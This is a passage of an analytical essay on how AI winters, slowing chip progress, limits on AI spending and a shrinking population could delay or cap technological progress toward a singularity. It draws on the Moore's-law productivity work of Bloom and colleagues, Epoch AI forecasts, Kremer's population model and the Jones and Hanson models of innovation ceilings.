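Speech recognition shows how much work could continue while AI was out of favour. At Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s, James and Janet Baker developed a statistical method for guessing words from how often they follow one another. They took it to IBM, where a large computer needed about an hour to decode one sentence. According to the National Research Council, they realised in late 1993 that desktop computers would soon be fast enough, and in 1997 their own company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. By then the basic method was more than twenty years old. Researchers had improved it, but a usable product also had to wait for faster computers.

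Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simulated neurons to fit examples, had a harder time. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of adjustable connections can recognise only a very limited range of patterns. Networks with more layers escape this limit, but researchers lacked a good way to train them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised one, called backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error.

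Small groups kept developing such networks through the 1990s and 2000s, including Hinton's in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Yann LeCun's, first at Bell Labs and later in New York. Haigh reports that in 1996 NCR built Bell Labs' handwritten digit recognition into machines that read cheques. Lighthill had written that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image recognition contest and won by a wide margin. They ran it on graphics chips, a cheap source of parallel computing power. Their success helped start the investment boom that followed.

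### How many years they cost

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued in *ROBOT* that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He described the years from 1960 to 1990 as a "big freeze". Computers became far cheaper, but AI researchers had less money and more people sharing it, so they worked on smaller machines. A typical AI program in 1990 still had about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), the same as in 1960. After that, the power available doubled every year. Moravec expected cheap machines with the capacity of a human brain in the 2020s.

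His figures allow a rough upper estimate of the delay. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI's Sudden Boil* gives the cost of an AI computer as the equivalent of millions of dollars in 1960 and a few thousand in 1990, a roughly thousandfold drop, while computing power stayed constant. If researchers in 1990 had still worked on machines costing millions, and if power rose in proportion to price, each program would have had about 1,000 MIPS. Typical AI computers reached that level in 2000, so the use of smaller machines delayed the field's access to this much computing power by about ten years. The winters can account for only part of this delay, because no funder would have bought a machine costing millions for every new graduate student.

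Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer, since a few people with large machines might be enough to lead the way. Computer chess is an example. Companies lent chess programmers their most powerful machines for prestige, and chess programs escaped the freeze. That supports Moravec's belief that computing power matters, but it also shows that researchers could get more of it when someone with money cared about the result.

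The opposing view is that the field lost years because it lost people and ideas. The most widely adopted AI textbook of the late 1970s never mentioned neural networks, and its main rival, published in 1983, dismissed them in two sentences. Few students would have thought of working on them. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whose account Haigh repeats, Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months in 2009 applying neural networks to speech at Microsoft and matched a system that the company had worked on for over a decade. This also suggests that the approach had been ready for some time, but we can't tell how long, because Hinton's group was using the computers of 2009.

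But the winters probably did not cause this neglect. Both textbooks appeared while AI was growing. They left out neural networks because the leaders of the field believed in symbolic methods, which apply rules of logic to coded facts. The failure of expert systems weakened that belief, and Haigh thinks this made room for new approaches. The later winter may therefore have brought modern AI forward. But grants also became scarcer, which left fewer openings for young researchers and may have held modern AI back. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by the 1990s neural networks were as unfashionable in universities as symbolic AI.

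The two views are easier to compare if one assumes that modern AI needed both hardware and ideas, and so arrived once the later of the two was ready. Suppose, for illustration, that the ideas would have been ready in 2000 and the hardware in 2010. A winter that set the ideas back by eight years would then have delayed nothing, and one that set them back by fifteen would have delayed modern AI by five years. Multi-layer networks were reading cheques by 1996, so some of the main ideas seem to have been ready before the hardware, which is evidence for a short delay.

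However, the dates are not independent. A better method can get the same result with less computing power, so a larger group of researchers in the 1990s might have succeeded with slower machines. They might also have built larger training sets, which neural networks needed as much as they needed fast chips.

Any figure for the delay is a guess. If all AI research had stopped during both winters, as they are usually dated, and nobody had forgotten anything, the delay would have been about twelve years. Research didn't stop, so a few years seems more likely than a decade. An argument for a longer delay would have to rely on Haigh's 25-year slump, but much of the work that led to modern AI was done during it.

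### Arguing from recoveries

The winters show that governments and companies can lose interest in AI for years without ending it. They also fit Bostrom's suggestion that a neglected technology gets easier to develop while people work on other things. AI researchers eventually used graphics chips that others had developed and trained their programs on material created for unrelated reasons. IBM's speech group, for example, got much of its text from 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions.

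This help came from a world economy that kept growing. Computer science as a whole also expanded quickly during the supposed AI winter of the 1970s. By Haigh's figures, American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject at the start of that decade and 15,121 ten years later. If chips and networks had stalled along with AI, the hardware would also have come later, or never. The winters are therefore decent evidence about the neglect of one field but weak evidence about a general slowdown.

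The AI winters give mixed support to Vinge's argument that rivalry keeps technology moving. Fear of Japan helped restart public funding in the 1980s. But the rivals then retreated at about the same time, without any treaty, because the same methods had disappointed all of them. Japan ended its Fifth Generation computer project in 1992. Competition gives people little reason to continue when nobody expects to win anything, although South Korea's AI funding rose steadily through those years.

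Another problem with using recoveries as evidence is that a list of delays includes only the stalls that ended. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, lost ground in the 1970s while AI gained it. Artificial life, an attempt in the 1990s to build a general science of living systems through simulation, also fizzled, in Haigh's word. Some of its work continues in systems biology, but the larger project did not recover, and people rarely mention either field as an example of delayed technology. Even within AI, the goal of machine intelligence recovered, but researchers pursued it by other means, and expert systems never regained their old position.

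Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next stalled field will recover as (s + 1)/(n + 2), after s recoveries in n cases picked at random. It assumes that, before any cases are seen, every recovery rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Two recoveries in two cases give 3/4. If Haigh is right that there was only one winter, one recovery in one case gives 2/3. But if the cases are on the list only because they recovered, they would all be recoveries whatever the true rate, and the chance stays at its initial value of 1/2.

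The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a coming "AI Winter" in 1984, and anyone listing stalled fields in 1995 could have included AI without knowing whether it would recover, so AI is not purely an example chosen in hindsight. A fair test would start from lists written at the time and count how many of the fields recovered.

Even if the two winters counted as a random sample, they would fall well short of supporting inevitability, which requires every stall below the takeover point to end in recovery. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next m stalls would all end in recovery is 3/(m + 3), which is 3/8 for five stalls and keeps falling as m grows.

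## Moore's law and the rising cost of progress

AI research recovered from its winters partly because the chip industry kept making computers cheaper. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, or about 35% growth a year, compounded continuously. Moore's law describes the industry's record, not a law of physics, and chip makers have often treated it as a target for their research.

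Until about 2005, shrinking transistors also let chips run faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. If engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in proportion, the transistor takes up half the area, uses half the power and switches about 1.4 times as fast. This rule is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. It broke down because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage without transistors leaking too much current.

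Processor speeds then levelled off at a few gigahertz, but transistor counts kept rising. Chip makers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at the same time, which suited neural networks because their calculations are easy to split up. Progress in computing for AI therefore continued after Dennard scaling reached a physical limit.

### What each doubling cost

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. The American Economic Review published their paper in 2020. They treat growth as the product of two things:

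growth rate = research productivity × research effort

For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" takes the growth rate to be a steady 35% a year from 1971. It measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

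Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, but chip density grew no faster. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The estimated fall is eightfold if the economists count only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, and 26-fold with a broader measure. They acknowledge that missing some research from the early years would exaggerate the decline, so they took care to include firms that are no longer well known.

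They found much the same in other fields. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on corn and soybean seeds rose about 23-fold in the forty years to 2009. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. But cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s before declining, and on one measure cotton research became slightly more productive throughout.

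Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply, argues that the decline is unsurprising because it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Needing about 25 times as many researchers for that seems modest. This is a fair point about the word "harder", but anyone who expects exponential growth to continue still has to explain where the extra researchers will come from.

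Design effort rose steeply just to keep computing capacity doubling at a constant pace, which also affects arguments for an intelligence explosion. Harris's *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper, reports that Bostrom's 2014 book assumes that roughly constant design effort doubled capacity every 18 months. If the effort had been constant, machines that increased it would speed up the doublings.

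### If research effort stops growing

Suppose research productivity falls by 7% a year, roughly as it did for chips, and chip density starts out growing at 35% a year. If research effort also grows by 7% a year, the two cancel out and density grows at 35% forever.

If effort grows by only 3% a year, the growth rate shrinks by 4% a year. As in the earlier example of shrinking growth, this caps the total, here at e^(0.35/0.04), or about 6,300 times the starting level. If effort doesn't grow at all, the cap is e^(0.35/0.07), or about 150 times the starting level.

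These ceilings exist only if productivity falls by 7% every year whatever researchers achieve. Bloom and colleagues discuss a different model, in which productivity falls because technology has advanced. If A is the level of technology and S is research effort, the growth rate is αA^(−β)S, where α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For chips, β is about 7/35, or 0.2. In this model, when research effort grows more slowly, technology advances more slowly, so productivity falls more slowly.

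In this model, density has no upper limit in any of the three cases. If effort grows at 3% a year, density growth eventually settles at 3/0.2 = 15% a year. If effort stays constant, density after t years is (1 + 0.07t)⁵ times its starting level. It passes 150 times that level after about 25 years and keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

| Growth in research effort | Productivity falls 7% every year regardless | Productivity falls as density rises |
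|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | No ceiling; density grows 35% a year | No ceiling; density grows 35% a year |
| 3% a year | Ceiling at about 6,300 times | No ceiling; growth settles at 15% a year |
| 0% | Ceiling at about 150 times | No ceiling; about 1,800 times after 50 years |

We can't tell from the history of chips which model is right, because density rose so steadily that technology advanced in step with time. The second model does explain why research productivity fell so fast in semiconductors, the field where research effort grew most. Neither model includes physical limits, such as the size of atoms. Even in the second model, technology could have a ceiling if research effort shrank permanently, as it might with a falling population.

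Progress without a ceiling can also be extremely slow. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole. At that value, if research effort stays constant and the technology index from the earlier example starts out growing at 1.5% a year, the index would take about 2.6 million years to rise 32-fold. With the 0.1% yearly risk assumed in that example, there would be almost no chance of reaching that level.

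Based on the figures for chips, a 32-fold rise at constant effort takes about 14 years. The outlook therefore depends heavily on whether the takeover point requires broad progress across the economy or mainly better computing.

### How long a ten-year slowdown would delay a singularity

A participant in a 2014 online forum discussion argued that a ten-year slowdown in computing would delay a singularity by far less than ten years. If people halved the share of the world's resources that goes into computing research for a decade and invested the difference in other kinds of growth, total research resources would still grow by about 7% a year and double over the decade. Computing's old share would then be worth twice as much when it was restored. The participant estimated the delay at about 1.75 years, and suggested that a neglected field full of easy discoveries might attract enough extra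 money to eliminate it.

The arithmetic is reasonable given the model's assumptions. When productivity falls as technology advances, the model makes the level of technology reached depend only on the total amount of research people have ever done. If the takeover point was originally 30 years away, annual research would by then be eight times its starting level, so people could make up for losing half of the first decade's research in less than a year. If it was 20 years away, this would take about 1.7 years.

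The delay depends largely on how fast resources grow. For a takeover point 30 years away, it is about 2.3 years if resources grow by 3% a year, and five years if they don't grow at all. The argument also relies on people eventually returning to computing, and on researchers being able to do the missed work later without having lost any skills.

Above all, it assumes that only computing slows down. If research in general instead stops growing for ten years and then resumes growth at 7% a year, a takeover point 30 years away arrives almost nine years late. If research stays at its starting level permanently, reaching the same total takes about 101 years instead of 30.

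The discussion began with a LessWrong post, *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, which questioned whether customers would keep paying for better computers. Its author had easily filled a 270-megabyte hard disk in the 1990s but felt no urgent need for more than the 500 gigabytes on a newer machine. Companies are unlikely to pay for thirty years of research for the sake of a distant singularity, so the products developed along the way have to sell. The post acknowledged that new uses for computers might revive demand, but considered it risky to count on several technologies advancing together.

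### Vinge's hardware scenarios

Vinge (2005) described three futures for hardware in a talk to computer professionals. It might grow exponentially and then collapse, perhaps because so much of the economy depends on semiconductors that could all fail at once. It might grow and then level off. Or it might keep growing at least long enough for people to create their successors. Vinge thought this last future, the singularity, was the most likely one that didn't involve a disaster.

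In the scenario where hardware levels off, either hardware designers run out of ideas or programmers can't manage software above a certain complexity. Software becomes more bloated but brings smaller gains, and large projects fail. Research in physics and materials science eventually suffers too, so hardware stops improving. Vinge expected some kinds of hardware to keep getting better even then, especially "simple, large structures" such as memory and signal-processing circuits.

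Part of this happened when the speed of single processors levelled off at about the time of the talk. But the chips that now run AI consist largely of many copies of simple arithmetic units and a great deal of memory, so they resemble the hardware that Vinge expected to keep improving. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Neural networks also let programmers avoid some of the complexity by training a system to recognise images or produce text instead of writing all the rules themselves.

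Vinge also proposed, half jokingly, that software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware performance, so each tenfold improvement in hardware brings the same gain. There is some evidence for this. Harris cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. If the pattern holds generally, a machine's abilities would keep increasing as long as its hardware improved, but halving the hardware's growth rate would halve the yearly gain in ability.

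How serious this is depends on how one measures ability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best models' scores on an index of capabilities have risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024. Yet the length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially. Neither measure shows how far away the takeover point is.

### The growth of computing for AI

Despite the concern in the 2014 post, the demand did appear, and much of it came from AI. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This growth comes from better chips and from customers spending more.

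According to Epoch AI, customers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. Spending rose 16-fold over that period, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. Most of the difference comes from the rush to buy chips in 2023. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, so the two contributed about equally to the growth in the computing power bought.

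Growth in the computing used to train individual models also depends heavily on growing inputs. Since 2018, the number of chips in the largest training runs has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, according to Epoch AI. Only the increase in chip speed is an improvement in technology. Training for more than about nine months is probably not worthwhile, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing replaced that growth, computing per training run would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

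### Power, chips and money up to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade, measured in total arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Limit | Largest possible training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
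| Electric power across several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data during training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. The wide ranges in its estimates show how uncertain they were, and it left open whether companies would be willing to pay for such a run.

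Later forecasts also identified power as a possible constraint. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extended past trends to June 2030. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that the leading machine would by then need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centres were approaching 1 gigawatt in November 2026. Building a site of that size takes about two years, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger sites take longer to build. But companies can shorten the wait by paying for their own power stations, so for at least several years, how much power they can get depends partly on how much they spend.

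Money may be the harder limit to overcome. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of world output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow later that year.

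OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their computing about fourfold a year because they started with a small share of the world's total, which has grown only about threefold a year. If the two companies began with 20% and both rates continued, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's spending on AI more than doubled every year. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

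A limit on spending growth would not stop progress. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year and chips kept improving at the recent rate, each year's purchases would provide about 49% more computing than the previous year's. But the evidence from Moore's law suggests that improving chips requires growing research effort. If chip companies could no longer afford to increase that effort, chip improvement would slow too.

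*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures an AI system's ability by its time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the system completes with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

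In their model, ability depends on computing and on the quality of algorithms, and researchers need computing for experiments to improve the algorithms. Slower growth in computing therefore slows progress both directly and by slowing improvements in algorithms, and halving the growth rate of computing also halves that of the time horizon. They tested one part of the model on two families of language models, in which developers had used the same methods at different scales. More computing lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the largest scales. They do not consider this test decisive.

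Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete such tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth has slowed.

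The forecast assumes that computing power, rather than the supply of human or machine researchers, limits progress in algorithms. If AI systems could greatly improve algorithms without much more computing power, the delays would be shorter.

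## Falling population and progress that stops short

Research effort can keep growing only if there are enough researchers. For most of history, the number of potential researchers rose because the population did. In 1960, population growth itself seemed to be heading toward a singularity. Growth then slowed and the singularity never came, a rare example of slower growth cancelling a singularity instead of delaying it.

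### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them. On this curve, population becomes infinite late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. For the exact date they chose Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. In July 2026, four months before that date, world population was about 8.3 billion, according to a German news report, Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*.

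The date was a joke, but the curve fitted two thousand years of data with a typical error of about 7%. If τ is the number of years left until late 2026, population is

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. The curve gives about 0.9 billion people 200 years before the end date, 1.9 billion at 100 years and 3.7 billion at 50 years. Each doubling takes about half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. This is called hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time.

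In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and so form coalitions against nature. A larger coalition may be more effective, so the growth rate rises with the number of people.

### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer gave a more specific explanation, based on invention. One person's invention can benefit everybody at no extra cost, so a population twice as large, with twice as many potential inventors, should improve its technology twice as fast. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines this with Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows until people have only just enough to live on, so better technology increases the population instead of making people richer.

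If p is population and c is a constant, the two assumptions together give

growth rate of population = c × p

Each addition to the population therefore speeds up the next, and population follows nearly the same curve that von Foerster and colleagues had found.

Kremer's estimates of world population go back a million years. Population growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it was about 2%. The early figures are rough, but three other sets of estimates also show growth rising with population.

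A trend like this can't by itself show that larger populations cause faster invention, because invention also makes larger populations possible. Kremer therefore looked at regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

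By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. This ranking matches the order of the regions by land area, which would happen by chance one time in 120. But there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers. The comparison supports the idea that population matters but does not show how much.

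### Why the loop broke

Disasters had interrupted the acceleration before. The Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million to 86 million, and the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people. World population was slightly smaller in 1400 than in 1200, but by 1500 it was higher than ever.

Prosperity ended the acceleration. As Kremer explains, incomes eventually rose faster than population could, and at high incomes people chose to have fewer children. World population grew about 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. To stay on the 1960 curve, growth would have had to rise from 1.6% to 1.9% and then 2.4% over those decades. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than the curve required, the total took some time to fall behind. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994 there were still slightly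 more people than the curve predicted. For the start of 2024, the curve predicts about 63 billion.

The population could never have become infinite. By late 2016, the curve required it to double in five years, which is faster than women can have children. But growth stopped accelerating long before it came near any biological limit.

World economic growth also stopped accelerating. According to McDonald's *The scary, scary singularity*, the economy took about 210 years to double after 1600 but only about 15 years after 1950. Since the mid-1960s, each doubling has taken about 20 years. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, connects the two changes. Societies used to have more children as they got richer, which also gave them more inventors. Now they buy tractors instead, which produce more food, but "tractors can't invent things". Alexander concludes that the singularity "got cancelled", though he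 thinks AI could restore the loop by letting people turn money into researchers again.

Alexander uses "singularity" to mean a runaway acceleration of economic growth, which is close to Kurzweil's sense of the word. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't need this acceleration, so if the economy kept doubling every 20 years, the end of the acceleration would only delay the takeover point. But a falling population makes it doubtful that the economy can keep doubling at that rate.

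### Jones's ceiling

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the falling productivity of chip research, asks what happens to technology when the population shrinks every year. He assumes that a fixed share of people come up with ideas, so the number of researchers falls with the population.

Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers. As in the earlier model of chip research, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With suitable units,

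dA/dt = L × A^(1−β)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of L × A^(−β).

Suppose that L starts at L₀ and shrinks at a constant rate n, so that L = L₀e^(−nt). Moving everything that contains A to one side gives

A^(β−1) dA = L₀e^(−nt) dt

Adding up both sides from today, when technology stands at A₀, to time t gives

(A^β − A₀^β)/β = (L₀/n)(1 − e^(−nt))

Today's growth rate is g₀ = L₀A₀^(−β), so L₀ can be replaced by g₀A₀^β. Solving for A then gives

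A = A₀[1 + (βg₀/n)(1 − e^(−nt))]^(1/β)

As time passes, e^(−nt) shrinks towards zero, and technology approaches a ceiling of

A₀(1 + βg₀/n)^(1/β)

For the economy as a whole, β is about 3. If technology now grows by 1% a year and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, the ceiling is today's level multiplied by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Half of that rise comes within the first 50 years. With a second set of plausible values, Jones finds that income per person could eventually rise by about 90% instead of 60%. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson, because living standards level off while the population vanishes.

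The ceiling exists because a research workforce that shrinks by 1% a year can never do more in total than about 100 years' work by today's researchers. If the population stayed constant, however small it was, research and technology would accumulate without limit. Jones points out that a low population therefore has very different consequences from a falling one.

Jones's model gives the clearest counterexample to the idea that any continued progress is enough for a singularity. In it, people improve their technology every year, but they never reach the takeover point if it is more than 1.6 times today's level. In the invented example, where it was 32 times today's level, they would reach it only if the population shrank by less than about 0.0001% a year. At that rate, the population would take some 750,000 years to halve.

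The outlook is very different if the takeover point depends mainly on computer chips, for which β is only about 0.2 and growth has been about 35% a year.

| Yearly fall in the number of researchers | Ceiling for the whole economy (β = 3, growth 1% at first) | Ceiling for chips (β = 0.2, growth 35% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9 times | 760,000 times |
| 1% | 1.6 times | 33,000 times |
| 2% | 1.4 times | 1,800 times |

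Even with a workforce shrinking by 1% a year, chips would become 32 times as dense in about 15 years, if physical limits allowed. A falling population therefore threatens a singularity mainly if machines can't take over research until there has been broad progress across the economy, or if that takeover is so far off that chip development also runs out of researchers.

The model also leaves out the loss of existing knowledge, which would lower the ceiling. Tasmania's small population lost the ability to make bone tools after the sea cut the island off. Kremer thinks such losses matter little for the world as a whole. They may matter more if the world's population keeps shrinking for centuries.

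### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson expects a less final outcome than an empty planet. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that innovation depends on the size of the world economy, because a larger economy gives more people a reason and the means to try new things. If the economy shrank to half its peak, there would be at most half as much innovation each year.

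He expects other problems to make the decline worse. Many modern production methods have high fixed costs that pay off only when a company sells a great deal, so companies with fewer customers would abandon some of these methods. They would also keep repairing complicated old systems, at rising cost, because they could not afford to replace them. The workforce would be older, and people might get out of the habit of innovating. Even if growth resumed, innovation would not return to its old rate until the economy had regained its old size.

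One reader objected that Hanson had shown only that innovation would slow, since people would keep having ideas as long as there were people. Hanson replied, with much the same reasoning as Jones, that in an exponentially shrinking economy, the fraction that each year's innovation adds to existing discoveries shrinks toward zero.

In about 2023, Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* put figures on this. Hanson assumed that the world economy would keep doubling every 24 years for another 30 years, then start to halve every H years. Everything it produced from then on would add up to a finite amount. An economy that kept doubling every D years would produce the same amount in

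D × log₂(1 + H/D) years

If women had an average of 1.48 children, population would halve about every 60 years. If the economy shrinks at the same rate, the formula gives 43 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace after the decline begins. Adding the 30 years before the decline brings the total to about 73. An average of 1.05 children gives a total of 58 years' worth, and 1.68 gives 92.

In the invented example, steady growth of 2% a year took 173 years to reach the takeover point. Hanson's 58 to 92 years' worth of progress would raise technology to only 3.2 to 6.3 times its starting level, far short of the 32 times needed. If he is right, a takeover point that is a century or more away at today's pace won't be reached until after the pause.

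In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson expects the pause to start in about 40 years and last several centuries. He thinks population will eventually recover because small, inward-looking groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, will keep growing while everyone else declines. He sees only an "off chance" of human-level AI before the pause.

A pause followed by a recovery would delay progress, whereas the permanent population decline Jones describes would limit how far it goes. But people would have to keep industrial society going during the pause. One of Hanson's readers doubted that they could, because supply chains change constantly and need engineers who can solve new problems. On this view, a declining society would either stay inventive or collapse.

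### Ways around the ceiling

A smaller population could still contain more researchers if a larger share of people did research. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* (For Our Posterity) mentions the talented people the world has missed out on because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. The Center for Global Development also calls for much less discrimination in who gets the chance to innovate.

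This would help, but only once, because the share can't rise above 100%. With the same figures as before, a tenfold increase in the number of researchers today would raise Jones's ceiling from 1.6 to 3.1 times the present level of technology. Reaching 32 times would take an increase of nearly 11,000-fold. If one person in a thousand now does research, putting everybody to work on it would give only a 1,000-fold increase. Much of this kind of growth has already happened. For Our Posterity quotes an estimate that temporary changes account for about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth in the United States since the 1950s.

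Parents with fewer children can also spend more on educating each one. Sandberg says the complexity researcher Francis Heylighen proposed that this shift explains why population stopped growing hyperbolically, and that better-educated people could keep technology accelerating. Jones doubts that education can make up for falling numbers. If each generation starts life knowing nothing and spends 16 years at school, it should become highly skilled, but there is no obvious reason for skill to grow exponentially from one generation to the next. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business that one highly educated person could hardly replace a billion people with an Einstein among them.

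Inherited machines and buildings do not solve the problem either. They would leave more equipment per person only if the population shrank faster than the equipment wore out. Jones puts population decline at 1% a year or less, and wear at 3% to 5% a year or more.

The simplest remedy would be for birth rates to recover. In Jones's model, the ceiling disappears once population permanently stops falling. But with β at 3 and today's number of researchers, technology would take about a million years to rise 32-fold. Renewed population growth would speed this up, but such a rise would remain unlikely on one planet because in the long run it requires roughly 33,000 times as many people.

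Governments may also act too late. Parents decide how many children to have without considering how those children's ideas might benefit others, so Jones thinks a society could gain by encouraging larger families. But as population falls, new ideas become fewer relative to existing ones, which weakens this reason for having more children. After a long enough decline, even a government that fully considered the benefit of new ideas would choose to let the population keep shrinking, and a temporary slowdown would become permanent.

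Hanson thinks governments could borrow money to pay people to have more children, since those children would later pay taxes. He doubts they will, because larger families might require people to give up things they value, such as long schooling and late marriage.

Groups with many children could reverse the decline without any government policy. Jones notes that ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. There were about 378,000 Amish in 2023, and if they doubled every 20 years, they would number 8 billion in just under 300 years. But small groups often grow in ways that large ones cannot. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that Amish growth has slowed since 2012 and that the 2023 population would have been about 600,000 if the earlier trend had continued.

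These groups might also have little interest in reaching the takeover point. If people who reject new technology led the recovery, there would be more potential researchers, but they would choose not to do research. Another reader thought a taboo on innovation could not last, since anyone who broke it could make a fortune as the world's only innovator. A third, who is ultra-Orthodox, said his community was fairly supportive of innovation, unlike the Amish. Hanson's pause would probably end sooner if communities like that reader's grew fastest.

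### Population peaks and AI forecasts

The remaining way to avoid the ceiling is for AI to take over research before the number of human researchers falls very far.

The United Nations expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (*WPP2024 Key Messages*, 2024). It expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, 6% fewer than it projected ten years earlier (United Nations press release, 2024). The decline from the peak would be less than 0.1% a year, much slower than in Jones's example.

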